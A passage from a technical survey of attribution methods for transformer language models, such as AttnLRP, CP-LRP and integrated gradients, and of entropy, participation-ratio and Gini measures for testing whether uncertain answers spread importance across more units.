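**Normalisation.** The rule treats the length of the vector as a constant and passes relevance through unchanged, which is why the two units in the example get 6 and 4. In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) identified attention heads and normalisation as the main reasons gradient-based explanations of transformers are unreliable. They showed that an ordinary linear approximation of normalisation loses more than 99% of the relevance to the bias term.

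The procedure takes about as long as computing gradients. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) describes an implementation that multiplies each input by a modified gradient from a single backward pass. Ancona and colleagues had already proved that the basic linear rule is equivalent to multiplying each input by a modified gradient, in which the ratio $f(z)/z$ replaces the slope of each activation function $f$.

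That ratio can falsely concentrate importance scores on a few features, as Ancona and colleagues found with sigmoid functions. At $z = 0.01$, a sigmoid's slope is 0.25 but the ratio is about 50. Llama models avoid such large ratios because their activation function is $z$ times a sigmoid, so the ratio always lies between 0 and 1.

### What conservation guarantees

Conservation means that the scores in every layer sum to the output being explained. This gives the scores a natural scale. If the logit is 10, a score of 3 accounts for 3 of those 10 points. The linear and product rules preserve the sum, apart from biases and $\varepsilon$, but the softmax rule doesn't. Achtibat and colleagues treat the bias term as one more neuron, so they count its share as preserved. They had good reason not to force that share back onto the units, because when they tried two older rules that do so, the scores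 for one Llama 2 answer reached about $10^{15}$ in size, compared with 4 under AttnLRP.

Another leak comes from positional encoding, the information about each token's position in the text. According to *Revisiting LRP*, existing methods ignore it and so violate conservation.

Even when conservation is exact, it applies to the sum of the scores across a whole layer, including every token position. Later attention layers can still use information from earlier positions, so the scores at the last position may account for most of the logit or only a little of it. If uncertain answers depend more on earlier positions, the last position's scores describe less of the computation for those answers, so researchers should report the share of the logit these scores account for in both certain and uncertain answers. Conservation also doesn't determine how spread out the scores are, since (10, 0), (5,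 5) and (60, −50) all sum to 10.

### Which output to explain

Backward methods start from a single number, and the probability of the answer is a poor choice. If the answer has one rival, the gradient scores for its probability $p$ equal the scores for the gap between the two logits multiplied by $p(1-p)$. This factor is 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5 but only 0.002 when $p$ is 0.998, so the confident answer's scores are about 125 times smaller if the scores for the logit gap are the same. Counting units above a fixed threshold would then give more important units for the uncertain answer. Achtibat and colleagues found a similar problem with AttnLRP, where relevance can vanish if the softmax is saturated, and they computed relevance only for logits.

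The logit of the chosen token avoids this but includes contributions that don't affect the choice. If a unit that represents "eighteenth century" adds 5 to the logit of every year from 1700 to 1799, it gets a high score for "1799" without helping the model choose between 1799 and 1796. The margin, which is the chosen token's logit minus the runner-up's, cancels that contribution.

The margin has its own bias, because close competition between answers can make its scores more diffuse even when each answer depends on only a few units. In the earlier example with a tie between two years, the logit scores were (8, 2, 0, 0) for "1799" and (0, 0, 8, 2) for "1796". Each answer depends on two units, but the margin scores are (8, 2, −8, −2), which involve all four. A sensible plan is to use the logit as the main output and the margin as a check, both at the first token where the sampled answers differ.

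A whole answer can be explained by adding up the scores for its tokens, as Achtibat and colleagues did for Mixtral's full-sentence answers. This works well for finding which words in a text supported an answer, but poorly for measuring spread. If one token depends entirely on unit 1 and the next entirely on unit 2, the total looks evenly divided, and longer answers will tend to look more diffuse.

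### The order of multiplication

Two programs that always give the same output should receive the same explanation, a property called implementation invariance. In *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, You, Zeng and colleagues (2025) proved that AttnLRP's product rule lacks this property. Their example multiplies 2, 3 and 4 to get 24. If the program computes (2 × 3) × 4, the final 4 receives half the relevance and the scores are 6, 6 and 12. If it computes 2 × (3 × 4), the scores are 12, 6 and 6. Removing any factor by setting it to zero makes the product zero, so scoring by removal gives each factor 24 in both cases.

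The same flaw changes the spread. Suppose a model multiplies four quantities, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$.

| Order of multiplication | Share of $a$ | Share of $b$ | Share of $c$ | Share of $d$ | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(ab)(cd)$ | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 2 bits |
| $((ab)c)d$ | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1.75 bits |

The function is identical, but the second version looks more concentrated. (Entropy in bits uses base-2 logarithms.)

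To measure the effect in a trained network, You and colleagues built two small attention networks with the same weights and no softmax, which let them multiply the matrices in either order. The networks classified handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, shrunk to 14 × 14 pixels, with about 85% accuracy. AttnLRP's scores for the two versions had a correlation of only 0.79, and their correlation with actual removal was 0.07 for one version and −0.07 for the other. Integrated gradients gave identical scores for both versions, but its correlation with removal was −0.37, so passing the invariance test doesn't make a method accurate.

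Standard attention has a softmax between the two multiplications, which prevents this reordering, so the size of the effect in Llama models is unknown. The order also stays fixed when comparing two answers from the same model. The halving could still matter if confident and uncertain answers depend on different routes, because information that passes through more products reaches the units in smaller shares.

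### Leaving out the softmax

Ali and colleagues had used a simpler method, CP-LRP, which treats attention weights as constants, so relevance passes only through the information that a head moves and not through the calculation of its attention weights. You et al. compared the two methods on BERT-base, a 12-layer model that classifies text rather than generating it. They used versions trained to judge whether film reviews were positive, with short texts from the SST dataset and longer ones from IMDB. For each text, they hid one token at a time and correlated the resulting changes in the logit with the tokens' scores.

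| Dataset | AttnLRP | CP-LRP | CP-LRP in layers 7–12 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.22 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| IMDB | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 |

The improvement on SST is large, and most of it comes from the middle and later layers. Changing only layer 10 raised the correlation to 0.32, while changing the first four layers brought it to just 0.24. IMDB showed almost no improvement, which You et al. suggest is because tokens in longer texts overlap more in what they convey.

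They attribute the gain to softmax, for which a linear approximation can badly mispredict the effect of a large change. But CP-LRP also drops the half share that AttnLRP gives to attention weights, so the experiment can't separate the two causes. CP-LRP also isn't always the better choice. It assigns no importance to attention weights, which would hide any difference between confident and uncertain answers that arises in them.

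### Stability under tiny changes

The scores from integrated gradients can change sharply when the input barely changes and the output stays the same. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, proposed a more stable version. At each step along the path, they divide the change in output, $\delta f$, among the features using weights that depend on the squared gradients:

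$$R_i = \sum_k w_i^{(k)}\,\delta f^{(k)}, \qquad w_i = \frac{\exp(g_i^2/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(g_j^2/\tau)}$$

A larger temperature $\tau$ makes the weights more equal, so a sudden spike in one gradient has less effect.

Myana and colleagues tested the method on image classifiers, including several vision transformers, but not on language models. They made small random changes to each of 100 images 50 times and recorded the largest shift in the importance scores. Across six models, the shift was about 1,600 to 16,000 times smaller than with ordinary integrated gradients. Much of that gain may come from the scores being smaller. On a measure that adjusts for the size of the scores, the improvement was 4- to 84-fold. On tests of whether the method ranked the right pixels highest, it was only 0.44% ahead of the best alternatives on average.

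The method is unsuitable for measuring spread because the result depends partly on the temperature. If two features have squared gradients of 6 and 0, they receive 88% and 12% of the weight when $\tau$ is 3, the value that Myana and colleagues recommend, but 55% and 45% when $\tau$ is 30. A high enough temperature would give every feature practically the same score, making the scores stable but useless for comparing features.

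Stability is still worth checking for other methods. Researchers can add a little noise to the hidden state, recompute the scores and see whether their spread changes by less than the difference between the two groups of answers.

### Deletion and insertion curves

A deletion curve shows how the output falls as researchers remove units, starting with the most important. If the scores are right, the curve should drop quickly in this order and slowly when researchers remove the least important units first. The gap between the average heights of the two curves measures faithfulness. For an insertion curve, researchers start with all the units removed and restore them one by one in the reverse order.

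Achtibat and colleagues ran this test on Llama 2 7B using 4,000 samples from each of two datasets. They scored input tokens and removed a token by setting its whole vector to zero.

| Method | Film reviews | Next word in Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | −0.01 | −0.07 |
| Gradient times activation | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.23 | 4.05 |
| CP-LRP | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 |

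AttnLRP is clearly the best of these, and gradient times activation is barely better than guessing. About half of AttnLRP's advantage over CP-LRP on film reviews came from its rules for attention, and the other half from its rule for the gates in the feed-forward networks. In BERT, which has no such gates, You and colleagues found that AttnLRP was slightly ahead on SST (0.83 to 0.79) but CP-LRP was ahead on IMDB (6.75 to 6.36).

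Their scores from actual removal did worse than either method, with gaps of 0.78 on SST and 3.14 on IMDB. The effect of removing each token alone is evidently a poor guide to the effect of removing many together.

These results concern input tokens. Achtibat and colleagues demonstrated the method on units inside a smaller model, Phi-1.5, which completed a sentence about where ice bears live with "Arctic". They used AttnLRP to find a neuron associated with cold. When they switched it off and amplified another neuron associated with sweets, the model placed the bears in a candy store. AttnLRP can therefore find neurons that affect the output, but one example isn't enough to show that it correctly measures the contributions of thousands of others.

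The size of the gap also depends on how spread out the scores are. In the first linear example, state A had scores of 9.0, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, while state B had scores of 3.0, 2.5, 2.5 and 2.0. Both sets are exactly right. For state A, the average logit is 2.98 when the most important units go first and 9.53 when the least important go first, a gap of 6.55. For state B, the averages are 5.88 and 6.63, a gap of only 0.75. Someone using this test to compare faithfulness between confident and uncertain answers would therefore wrongly conclude that the scores were worse for the more diffuse group. The test is suitable only for comparing methods on the same answers.

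### Soft removal

Some researchers use a gentler test that removes each token with a probability that depends on its score. Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues (2025) applied such a test in *Noiser* to six language models with 0.5 billion to 9 billion parameters. The table gives the logarithm of how much better each method did than random scores, averaged over the models.

| Method | Recalling facts | Matching related words | Continuing biographies |
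|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times activation | 0.59 | 2.40 | 2.04 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.48 | 2.25 | 1.78 |
| Removing one token at a time | 0.46 | 3.01 | 3.67 |

Here gradient times activation beats integrated gradients on all three tasks, the reverse of what Achtibat and colleagues found.

Part of the disagreement may come from the test. Huang and Chan (2026) point out in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* that it favours methods with larger average scores. If four tokens have scores of 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the test for whether the important tokens are sufficient keeps 1.2 of them on average. With scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7, it keeps 3.2, so the output changes less merely because more of the text is left. This gives diffuse scores an unfair advantage, whereas deletion curves have the opposite problem.

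Huang and Chan correct this by raising all the scores to a power chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share of tokens. They then repeat the test at different shares. A model that gives the same answer from only a small share of the input has compact evidence for it.

Researchers could use the same idea to test the claim about uncertain answers more directly. Wang and colleagues passed the highest-scoring coordinates to a probe. Researchers could instead keep those coordinates in the language model and replace the rest with average values. If uncertain answers draw on more units, researchers should have to keep more coordinates to recover the logit of the model's original answer when that answer is uncertain.

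### Agreement with actual removal

Correlation with removal, which You and colleagues used, can miss changes in how spread out the scores are. For example, adding 2 to each of state A's scores gives 11.0, 2.4, 2.3 and 2.3. The new scores have a correlation of 1 with the originals, but the top unit's share has fallen from 90% to 61%.

A better check compares the spread itself. For a few hundred answers, researchers can score every coordinate by removal and by the faster method, then see whether both methods give the same difference in spread between confident and uncertain answers. They should also remove random groups of 10 or 100 coordinates and compare the fall in the logit with the sum of the group's scores. Ancona and colleagues proposed a test of this kind, called Sensitivity-n, which would catch some of the redundancy that single removals miss.

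### Randomised weights

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) proposes testing importance scores by replacing a trained model's weights with random ones and computing the scores again. If the scores hardly change, they can't reflect what the model learned.

For spread, the important comparison is between uncertain and confident answers. Suppose uncertain answers have more diffuse scores in the trained model, and researchers then randomise all the layers after the one they are scoring while still explaining the same output token. If the difference remains, it comes from the shape of the hidden states, not from how the later layers use them. If it remains after they randomise the whole model, it must come from the prompts or the architecture, for example because rare names take up more tokens.

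### Removing and retraining

Hooker and colleagues introduced remove-and-retrain in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2019), although Wang and colleagues credit it to Adebayo. In the original test, researchers remove the highest-scoring features from all the training data, train the whole model again and measure how much accuracy falls.

Retraining a large language model for every method would be too expensive, so Wang and colleagues retrained only their probe. As with any probe, success shows that the remaining coordinates contain the year, but not that the language model's later layers use them. The test is therefore a useful addition to removing coordinates inside the model, but can't replace it.

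### The weakness of zeros

Most of these checks set units to zero, so they share a weakness with the masking experiment. The output may change because the input is unfamiliar rather than because the missing unit mattered. For example, zero is far outside the usual range of a coordinate that normally stays near 50, and deleting words can leave a sentence unlike anything in the training data.

Replacing a unit's value with its average over many questions is usually better, and using its value from another question is better still, because that value certainly occurs in practice. Values from different questions can still form an unusual combination, so it makes sense to try both methods.

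Adding noise is another option. Ghasemi Madani and colleagues find the most noise that can be added to each token before the model changes its answer, then use the smallest of these limits for every token in the prompt. This avoids extreme inputs, but uncertain answers change more easily, so their prompts would get less noise. A comparison of the spread of importance scores between certain and uncertain answers should use the same amount of noise for both.

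### Which scores to use

Replacing each coordinate of a single hidden state with its average value is the best reference for checking the coordinates' importance scores. This method depends only on what the model computes, requires no propagation rules and is computationally feasible in the later layers. Its main weakness is that it can underrate units that compensate for one another, so researchers should also use AttnLRP, which can give such units credit.

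AttnLRP is the most practical choice for scoring neurons across many layers. Researchers should check its scores against the effect of removing neurons on a sample of answers, and repeat the analysis with CP-LRP, which treats attention weights as constants. If the difference in spread disappears with CP-LRP, it depends either on a part of AttnLRP that is known to be inaccurate or on which tokens the model attends to. Further tests would be needed to determine which.

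Integrated gradients is acceptable as an extra check if the baseline is an average state and the scores sum to the right total. Gradient times activation is too noisy to support a conclusion by itself. The entropy-regularised method biases the measurement toward diffuse scores.

None of the studies above tested whether a method is equally accurate for confident and uncertain answers. This matters because a generally accurate method can still mislead if it fails mainly on uncertain answers. Large errors can still allow a fair comparison if they are similar in both groups. Until someone tests this, a difference in spread is credible only if removal and AttnLRP both show it.

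## Turning importance scores into one number for spread

Scoring one hidden state of Llama 3.1 8B gives 4,096 importance scores for each answer. To compare uncertain answers with confident ones, researchers have to reduce each list of scores to a single number for spread. Several formulas do this, and the choice of formula sometimes changes which of two answers has the more diffuse scores.

### From scores to shares

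Most measures start by turning the scores $R_i$ into shares that add up to one:

$$p_i = \frac{|R_i|}{\sum_j |R_j|}$$

Dividing by the total removes the overall size of the scores, so an answer doesn't look more diffuse just because its logit is larger. The absolute values are needed because entropy uses the logarithm of each share, which is undefined for negative shares. If two units score 60 and −50, dividing by their sum of 10 would give shares of 6 and −5. With absolute values, the shares are about 0.55 and 0.45.

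Taking absolute values gives evidence against an answer the same weight as evidence for it. The alternative is to drop the negative scores, as *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) does when it measures how much of a feature's positive effect goes to a few words in the vocabulary. The choice matters most when researchers explain the margin between two answers. In the earlier example of a tie between 1799 and 1796, the margin scores were (8, 2, −8, −2), so dropping the negative scores would reduce the number of units counted from four to two. It makes sense to use absolute values for the main analysis and repeat it with positive scores only.

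*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* instead uses softmax to compute entropy. Softmax accepts negative scores, but its output depends on their scale. It turns scores of 2 and 1 into shares of 73% and 27%, but scores of 20 and 10 into 99.995% and 0.005%. Softmax is a poor choice here because answers with large logits would tend to look concentrated.

### Four measures

Shannon entropy, which earlier measured how much a model's answers vary, works equally well on shares:

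$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

The exponential of the entropy, $e^H$, is an effective number of units. For example, eight equal shares have an entropy of $\ln 8$, so their effective number is 8.

The participation ratio is another effective number, based on squared shares:

$$PR = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}$$

It is also 8 for eight equal shares. (In some fields, researchers square the scores before computing the shares, which can give a much smaller result, so a report should specify the formula.)

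The Gini index measures concentration, so a high value means low spread. With $N$ shares sorted from smallest to largest, it is

$$G = 1 - 2\sum_{k=1}^{N} p_{(k)}\,\frac{N-k+\frac12}{N}$$

It is 0 when all shares are equal and $1 - 1/N$ when one unit has everything.

The 90% count is the smallest number of units whose shares add up to at least 90%.

The table shows all four measures for the two hidden states from the first worked example. State A had scores of 9.0, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and state B had scores of 3.0, 2.5, 2.5 and 2.0.

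| Measure | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Effective number by entropy | 1.54 | 3.96 |
| Participation ratio | 1.23 | 3.92 |
| Gini index | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| 90% count | 1 | 4 |

All four agree that state B is more diffuse.

### A case where they disagree

Two other answers, C and D, have less similar patterns. In C, one unit has a share of 0.5 and fifty others have 0.01 each. In D, eight units have a share of 0.125 each. Comparing their Gini indices requires the same number of units in both answers, so we add 43 units with a share of zero to D.

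| Measure | Answer C | Answer D | More diffuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective number by entropy | 14.1 | 8 | C |
| Participation ratio | 3.9 | 8 | D |
| Gini index, 51 units | 0.48 | 0.84 | C |
| 90% count | 41 | 8 | C |

The disagreement comes from the fifty small shares. They contribute 2.30 of C's entropy of 2.65, but only 0.005 of the sum of its squared shares, 0.255. Entropy responds strongly to a long tail of small shares, while the participation ratio depends mostly on the largest ones.

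Both effective numbers belong to a family that ecologists call Hill numbers, which they use to count species:

$$D_q = \left(\sum_i p_i^q\right)^{1/(1-q)}$$

*Entropy and Diversity* (2020) explains that a higher order $q$ makes the measure less sensitive to rare species, which here correspond to units with small shares. Order 0 counts every unit with a nonzero share. Order 1, defined as a limit, gives $e^H$, order 2 gives the participation ratio, and infinite order gives one divided by the largest share. For answer C, the effective number is 51 at order 0, 14.1 at order 1, 3.9 at order 2 and 2 at infinite order. For answer D, it is 8 at every order. C is therefore more diffuse than D at orders below about 1.3 and less diffuse above that.

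Order 0 is useless for real importance scores because hardly any of them are exactly zero. *Unknown sparsity in compressed sensing* (2015) proposes entropy-based effective numbers because a plain count of nonzero entries is sensitive to tiny ones.

Changing the cut-off can also reverse the ranking that a percentage count gives. C needs one unit to reach 50% and D needs four, but to reach 90%, C needs 41 and D needs eight.

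A cumulative curve shows in advance whether such reversals are possible. Researchers sort the units from most to least important and plot the share of total importance held by the top 1, top 2, top 3 and so on. If one answer's curve is never below the other's, none of the four measures will rank that answer as more diffuse. State A's curve is above state B's until both reach 100%. The curves for C and D cross between four and five units, so their ranking depends on which part of the curve the measure emphasises.

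### How noise creates a tail

A long tail may reflect either real contributions or error in the scores. Suppose one unit scores 10 and the other 4,095 each score 0.01 or −0.01 because the attribution method is slightly inaccurate. The small scores nearly cancel, so the total is still about 10. But their absolute values add up to 40.95, so they make up 80% of the shares. The effective number is then about 1,313 by entropy and 26 by participation ratio, and the 90% count is 3,587, although only one unit matters.

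Noise can also create a difference in effective number between two answers. If the important unit scores 5 instead of 10 and the noise stays the same, the effective number rises to about 2,337 by entropy and 83 by participation ratio, so the answer with weaker evidence would seem to draw on more units. The participation ratio gives a much smaller number in both cases, but that number still more than triples.

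4,096 scores drawn at random from a bell curve centred on zero have a participation ratio of about 2,600 and a Gini index of about 0.41. Importance scores with a participation ratio and Gini index near these values may be mostly noise.

### What each measure guarantees

Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, compared fifteen measures of concentration using six criteria, some of which economists originally developed for inequality of wealth. Applied to importance scores, the criteria are:

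- **Robin Hood:** moving some importance from a high-scoring unit to a lower-scoring one reduces concentration, provided that their order doesn't reverse.
- **Scaling:** multiplying every score by the same positive number changes nothing.
- **Rising Tide:** adding the same positive amount to every score reduces concentration, unless they were already equal.
- **Cloning:** duplicating the whole list of scores changes nothing.
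- **Bill Gates:** once a unit's score is large enough, raising it further increases concentration.
- **Babies:** adding units with a score of zero increases concentration.

Of the fifteen measures, only the Gini index met all six criteria. The table applies these criteria to the measures above. Some entries follow directly from the formulas, because Hurley and Rickard didn't test the 90% count and used squared scores for Shannon entropy.

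| Criterion | Effective number by entropy | Participation ratio | Gini index | 90% count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin Hood | Yes | Yes | Yes | May not change |
| Scaling | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rising Tide | Yes | Yes | Yes | May not change |
| Cloning | No, doubles | No, doubles | Yes | No, roughly doubles |
| Bill Gates | Yes | Yes | Yes | Stops changing at 1 |
| Babies | No, stays the same | No, stays the same | Yes | No, stays the same |

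One entry contradicts Hurley and Rickard, who conclude that a measure equal to $1/\sqrt{PR}$ fails Rising Tide. Their proof contains an algebra mistake. Adding a constant always moves the shares closer to equality, which raises the participation ratio. In their example, raising scores of (1, 3, 5) to (1.5, 3.5, 5.5) increases the ratio from 2.31 to 2.46. They also list the Hoyer measure as passing, even though it is the same quantity rescaled for the number of units.

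A measure that is supposed to count units should fail Cloning and Babies. If two copies of a network each used eight neurons, the total would be sixteen, and adding a thousand idle neurons wouldn't change it. The Gini index instead describes what fraction of the available units matter. The claim that uncertain answers draw on more units is about how many units are used, so the effective numbers fit it better than the Gini index does.

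Dividing the participation ratio (PR) by the number of units (N) gives a fraction that meets all six criteria and is more useful for comparing models or layers of different sizes. *Toward Unifying Group Fairness Evaluation from a Sparsity Perspective* (2025) reports that the PQ index also meets all six. With its two settings at 1 and 2, this index equals $1 - \sqrt{PR/N}$, so it ranks answers in exactly the reverse order of the fraction.

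### Adjusting for the number of units

A common adjustment is to divide the entropy by its maximum, $\ln N$, which gives a value between 0 and 1. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) does this to compare how attribution scores are distributed across layers in models of different depths.

Importance scores can look more spread out just because the input is larger, unless the measure adjusts for input size. *TriGuard* (Mahato, Poudel and Dhungana, 2025) measured the entropy of integrated-gradients scores in image classifiers. For one small network, the entropy was 6.06 on pictures of clothing and 7.40 on colour photographs. The paper suggests that the photographs had higher entropies because they were more complex, but they also have more input values (3,072, compared with 784). Assuming natural logarithms, the effective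 numbers of inputs are about 430 for the clothing pictures and 1,640 for the photographs, or 55% and 53% of the totals, so the scores are about equally spread out relative to input size.

Normalised entropy can make large changes in spread look small. With 4,096 coordinates, doubling the effective number always adds 1/12, or about 0.083. If the coordinates were equally important, the increase from 819 to 1,638 in Wang and colleagues' masking experiment would raise normalised entropy only from about 0.81 to 0.89. Normalised entropy also fails Cloning. It is 0.70 for an output that depends equally on half of 10 units, but 0.85 for one that depends equally on half of 100 units.

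The Gini index is hard to read when only a few units matter. If eight of 4,096 units share all the importance equally, it is 0.998, and if sixteen do, it is 0.996. It works better when a larger fraction of units matters, falling from 0.80 for 819 units to 0.60 for 1,638.

The number also depends on how researchers treat units of different sizes. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) divided GPT-2's hidden state into subspaces, which are groups of directions, and measured how much altering each one affected the output. In one test with 11 subspaces, the Gini index was 0.46 for the raw effects, 0.22 after dividing each effect by the number of dimensions in the subspace, and 0.52 after dividing by its variance. The paper treats values above 0.6 as good, but this threshold wouldn't suit 4,096 coordinates, where 0.6 could mean that 1,638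 of them matter equally.

### Disagreement in practice

The measures also give conflicting rankings on real scores. Myana and colleagues, who developed the entropy-regularised version of integrated gradients, compared five concentration measures on the scores that six attribution methods gave for image classifiers. Their method had the most concentrated scores on all six networks when measured by normalised entropy. When measured by the Gini index, IDGI, a method that weights features by their squared gradients, ranked first on five of the six, with their method in the middle.

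They attribute this to how the scores are distributed. IDGI gives a few pixels extremely high scores, which improves its Gini index, while their method leaves a quieter background, which improves its entropy score. That may well be right, but they computed the entropy from a greyscale image of the scores and the Gini index from a different rendering. The renderings must have been very different, because on one network ordinary integrated gradients had a normalised entropy of 0.998 and a Gini index of 0.70. No single set of shares over an image of ordinary size could have both, since such a high entropy limits the Gini index to about 0.13. The experiment therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the formulas, though answers C and D show that the formulas can disagree by themselves.

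The comparison also shows that concentrated scores can be wrong. IDGI had the second-lowest entropy on every network, yet the pixels it highlighted overlapped the least with the object in the picture. Myana and colleagues conclude that concentration can increase without any noise being removed. Shuffling a map's pixels would make it meaningless without changing its entropy or Gini index. Likewise, if an attribution method gave the right scores to the wrong neurons in a language model, every measure of spread would stay the same.

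Low entropy also doesn't guarantee stable scores. Mahato and colleagues compared entropy with how far the integrated-gradients scores moved when they replaced a black baseline with a blurred image. Across about 15 combinations of classifier and dataset, the correlation was only −0.22, which could easily be chance with so few combinations.

### Within-answer and between-answer spread

Entropy can separate the spread within each answer from the differences between answers. Suppose a researcher scores $K$ sampled answers to the same question, converts each set of scores to shares $p^{(k)}$, and averages the shares to get $\bar p$. Then

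$$H(\bar p) = \frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K} H\big(p^{(k)}\big) + JSD$$

The last term is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far the individual sets of shares differ from their average:

$$JSD = \frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_i p_i^{(k)}\ln\frac{p_i^{(k)}}{\bar p_i}$$

It is zero when all the answers have the same shares and at most $\ln K$.

Consider two answers that each depend equally on ten units:

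| Units in common | Effective number within each answer | JSD | Effective number for the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.35 | 14.1 |
| 0 | 10 | 0.69 | 20 |

In the last row, each answer has an entropy of $\ln 10$ and the average has an entropy of $\ln 20$. The additional $\ln 2$ comes entirely from the divergence, because neither answer is more diffuse than before. The effective numbers multiply, so 10 units within each answer times 2 distinct sets gives 20. According to *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity* (2019), the exponential of entropy is the only measure that meets the usual requirements for diversity and also splits into independent within-group and between-group parts. This is a good reason to include entropy despite its sensitivity to noise.

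The identity provides a direct test of Wang and colleagues' argument that varied answers depend on different features. If that is the whole explanation, uncertain questions should have a higher divergence but the same average within-answer entropy.

A higher divergence would not be very informative, however, because the variety of the answers limits it. Identical answers scored at the same position have identical scores, so only different answers can add to the divergence, and it can never exceed the entropy of the answers. When a model gives 1799 nine times and 1796 once, the answer entropy is 0.33, so combining the answers can multiply the effective number by at most $e^{0.33}$, or about 1.4. For ten different answers, the limit is 10. Some association between uncertainty and between-answer spread is therefore almost guaranteed, however the model works. Only the within-answer term can add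 information that the sampled answers don't already show.

For the same reason, researchers should compute the entropy of each answer before averaging. Averaging the shares first would mix in differences between answers or questions, which can make a group look more diffuse than any of its members.

### Normalised entropy in reasoning models

In *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) applied normalised entropy to the reasoning text that some models write before answering. They used four models, each with 8 or 14 billion parameters, and five datasets of maths problems, logic puzzles and multiple-choice questions.

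The units were passages of the prompt and of the model's output. The researchers removed each passage in turn, ran the model on what was left, and recorded how the average log probability of each later passage changed. They fitted a linear model to turn these changes into importance scores. For each output passage, they computed the entropy of the absolute scores of all earlier passages and divided it by the logarithm of the number of those passages.

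The scores were usually most spread out for a Qwen3 model trained on reasoning text from DeepSeek, followed by the original Qwen3 model. Entropy generally rose gradually or stayed level during the reasoning, then fell sharply near the end, so the last passages depended on relatively few earlier ones. On the logic puzzles, entropy rose to a peak before the final drop.

The difference between models may be partly due to the length of their reasoning. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that normalisation only partially corrects for length, and the model with the highest entropy also wrote the longest reasoning. A passage's normalised entropy rises with length if the passage depends on a fixed fraction of the earlier passages, as in the example with half of 10 and half of 100 units, and falls if it depends on a fixed number of them.

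Noise is another possible explanation. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the average absolute score was 0.05 for the DeepSeek-trained Qwen3 model and 0.23 for the 14-billion-parameter model. Longer reasoning lowers this average, but if the real effects were also weaker, small irrelevant changes in probability would make up a larger share of the total and raise the entropy. Reporting the participation ratio as well would help check this.

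The experiment doesn't test whether uncertain answers have higher entropy, because Wei and colleagues didn't group the outputs by uncertainty. They leave a comparison by correctness or difficulty for future work. The experiment also measures spread over passages of text, which may not match spread over units inside the model.

### Which measures to report

*Perceived risk evolution in automated driving inferred from large-scale discrete ratings* (2025), a study of how risky people find automated driving, is a good precedent for reporting several measures together. It gives the entropy of the importance scores, the corresponding effective number and the largest single share.

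For language models, the best combination of measures is the effective number by entropy, the participation ratio and the largest share, all computed from absolute scores for each answer separately. The claim that importance is more dispersed in uncertain answers is much more convincing if both the entropy-based number and the participation ratio are higher for them than for confident answers. If only the entropy-based number is higher, the difference lies in the tail of low-scoring units, and researchers should check whether removing those units together changes the logit. If only the participation ratio is higher, importance is more evenly divided among the leading units, but the answer doesn't necessarily draw on more of them.

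Effective numbers can vary widely, so comparing their logarithms is better. Two answers with effective numbers of 10 and 1,000 have an ordinary average of 505, which is close to neither, while averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 100. Plotting each group's average cumulative curve will show where any difference between the groups comes from.

The 90% count is easy to understand and worth including, but its cut-off is too arbitrary for it to be the main test. The Gini index adds little when every answer has the same number of units. For comparisons between layers or models of different sizes, the participation ratio divided by the number of units serves the same purpose as the Gini index and is easier to interpret. Where researchers have scored several answers to one question, they should report the Jensen–Shannon divergence separately, alongside the entropy of the answers, which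 is its upper bound.

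## Ruling out other causes of a difference in spread

Even if uncertain answers have a higher effective number of units than confident ones with both removal scoring and AttnLRP, the difference could still come from something that usually accompanies uncertainty, such as a lower logit, a longer name or a less famous person.

Few studies have directly measured how attribution entropy varies with a language model's confidence, and the closest evidence comes from much simpler models. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) added columns of random noise to tables of data, trained random forests and logistic regressions on them, and scored each column's contribution to individual predictions. When a prediction had high epistemic uncertainty, the kind that comes from limited knowledge, the noise columns received a larger share of the total score. This result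 resembles the claim about language models, but the size of the output could also explain it.

### Output size

In this constructed case, one unit contributes 8 to the logit of one answer and 2 to the logit of another. For both answers, 50 background units score 0.05 each and another 50 score -0.05 each.

| | Main unit scores 8 | Main unit scores 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Logit | 8 | 2 |
| Total absolute background | 5 | 5 |
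| Share of the main unit | 62% | 29% |
| Effective number by entropy | 11.4 | 48.8 |
| Participation ratio | 2.6 | 11.5 |

The background is identical, yet both effective numbers more than quadruple. Agreement between the two measures is therefore no protection against this problem.

Researchers can test whether the increase in spread is an artefact by replacing the 50 positive background units with their average values, all at once. If the logit barely moves, the small scores were mostly noise and the higher spread is an artefact. If it falls by about 2.5, the units do contribute, and weak evidence makes up a larger share of the support for the second answer. The higher spread would then be the claimed effect, at least in the version of the claim where uncertain answers lack a strong association. Even so, the second answer draws on the same 101 units as the first, and only the leading unit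 contributes less.

A low logit also isn't the same thing as uncertainty, which depends on how the logit compares with those of rival answers.

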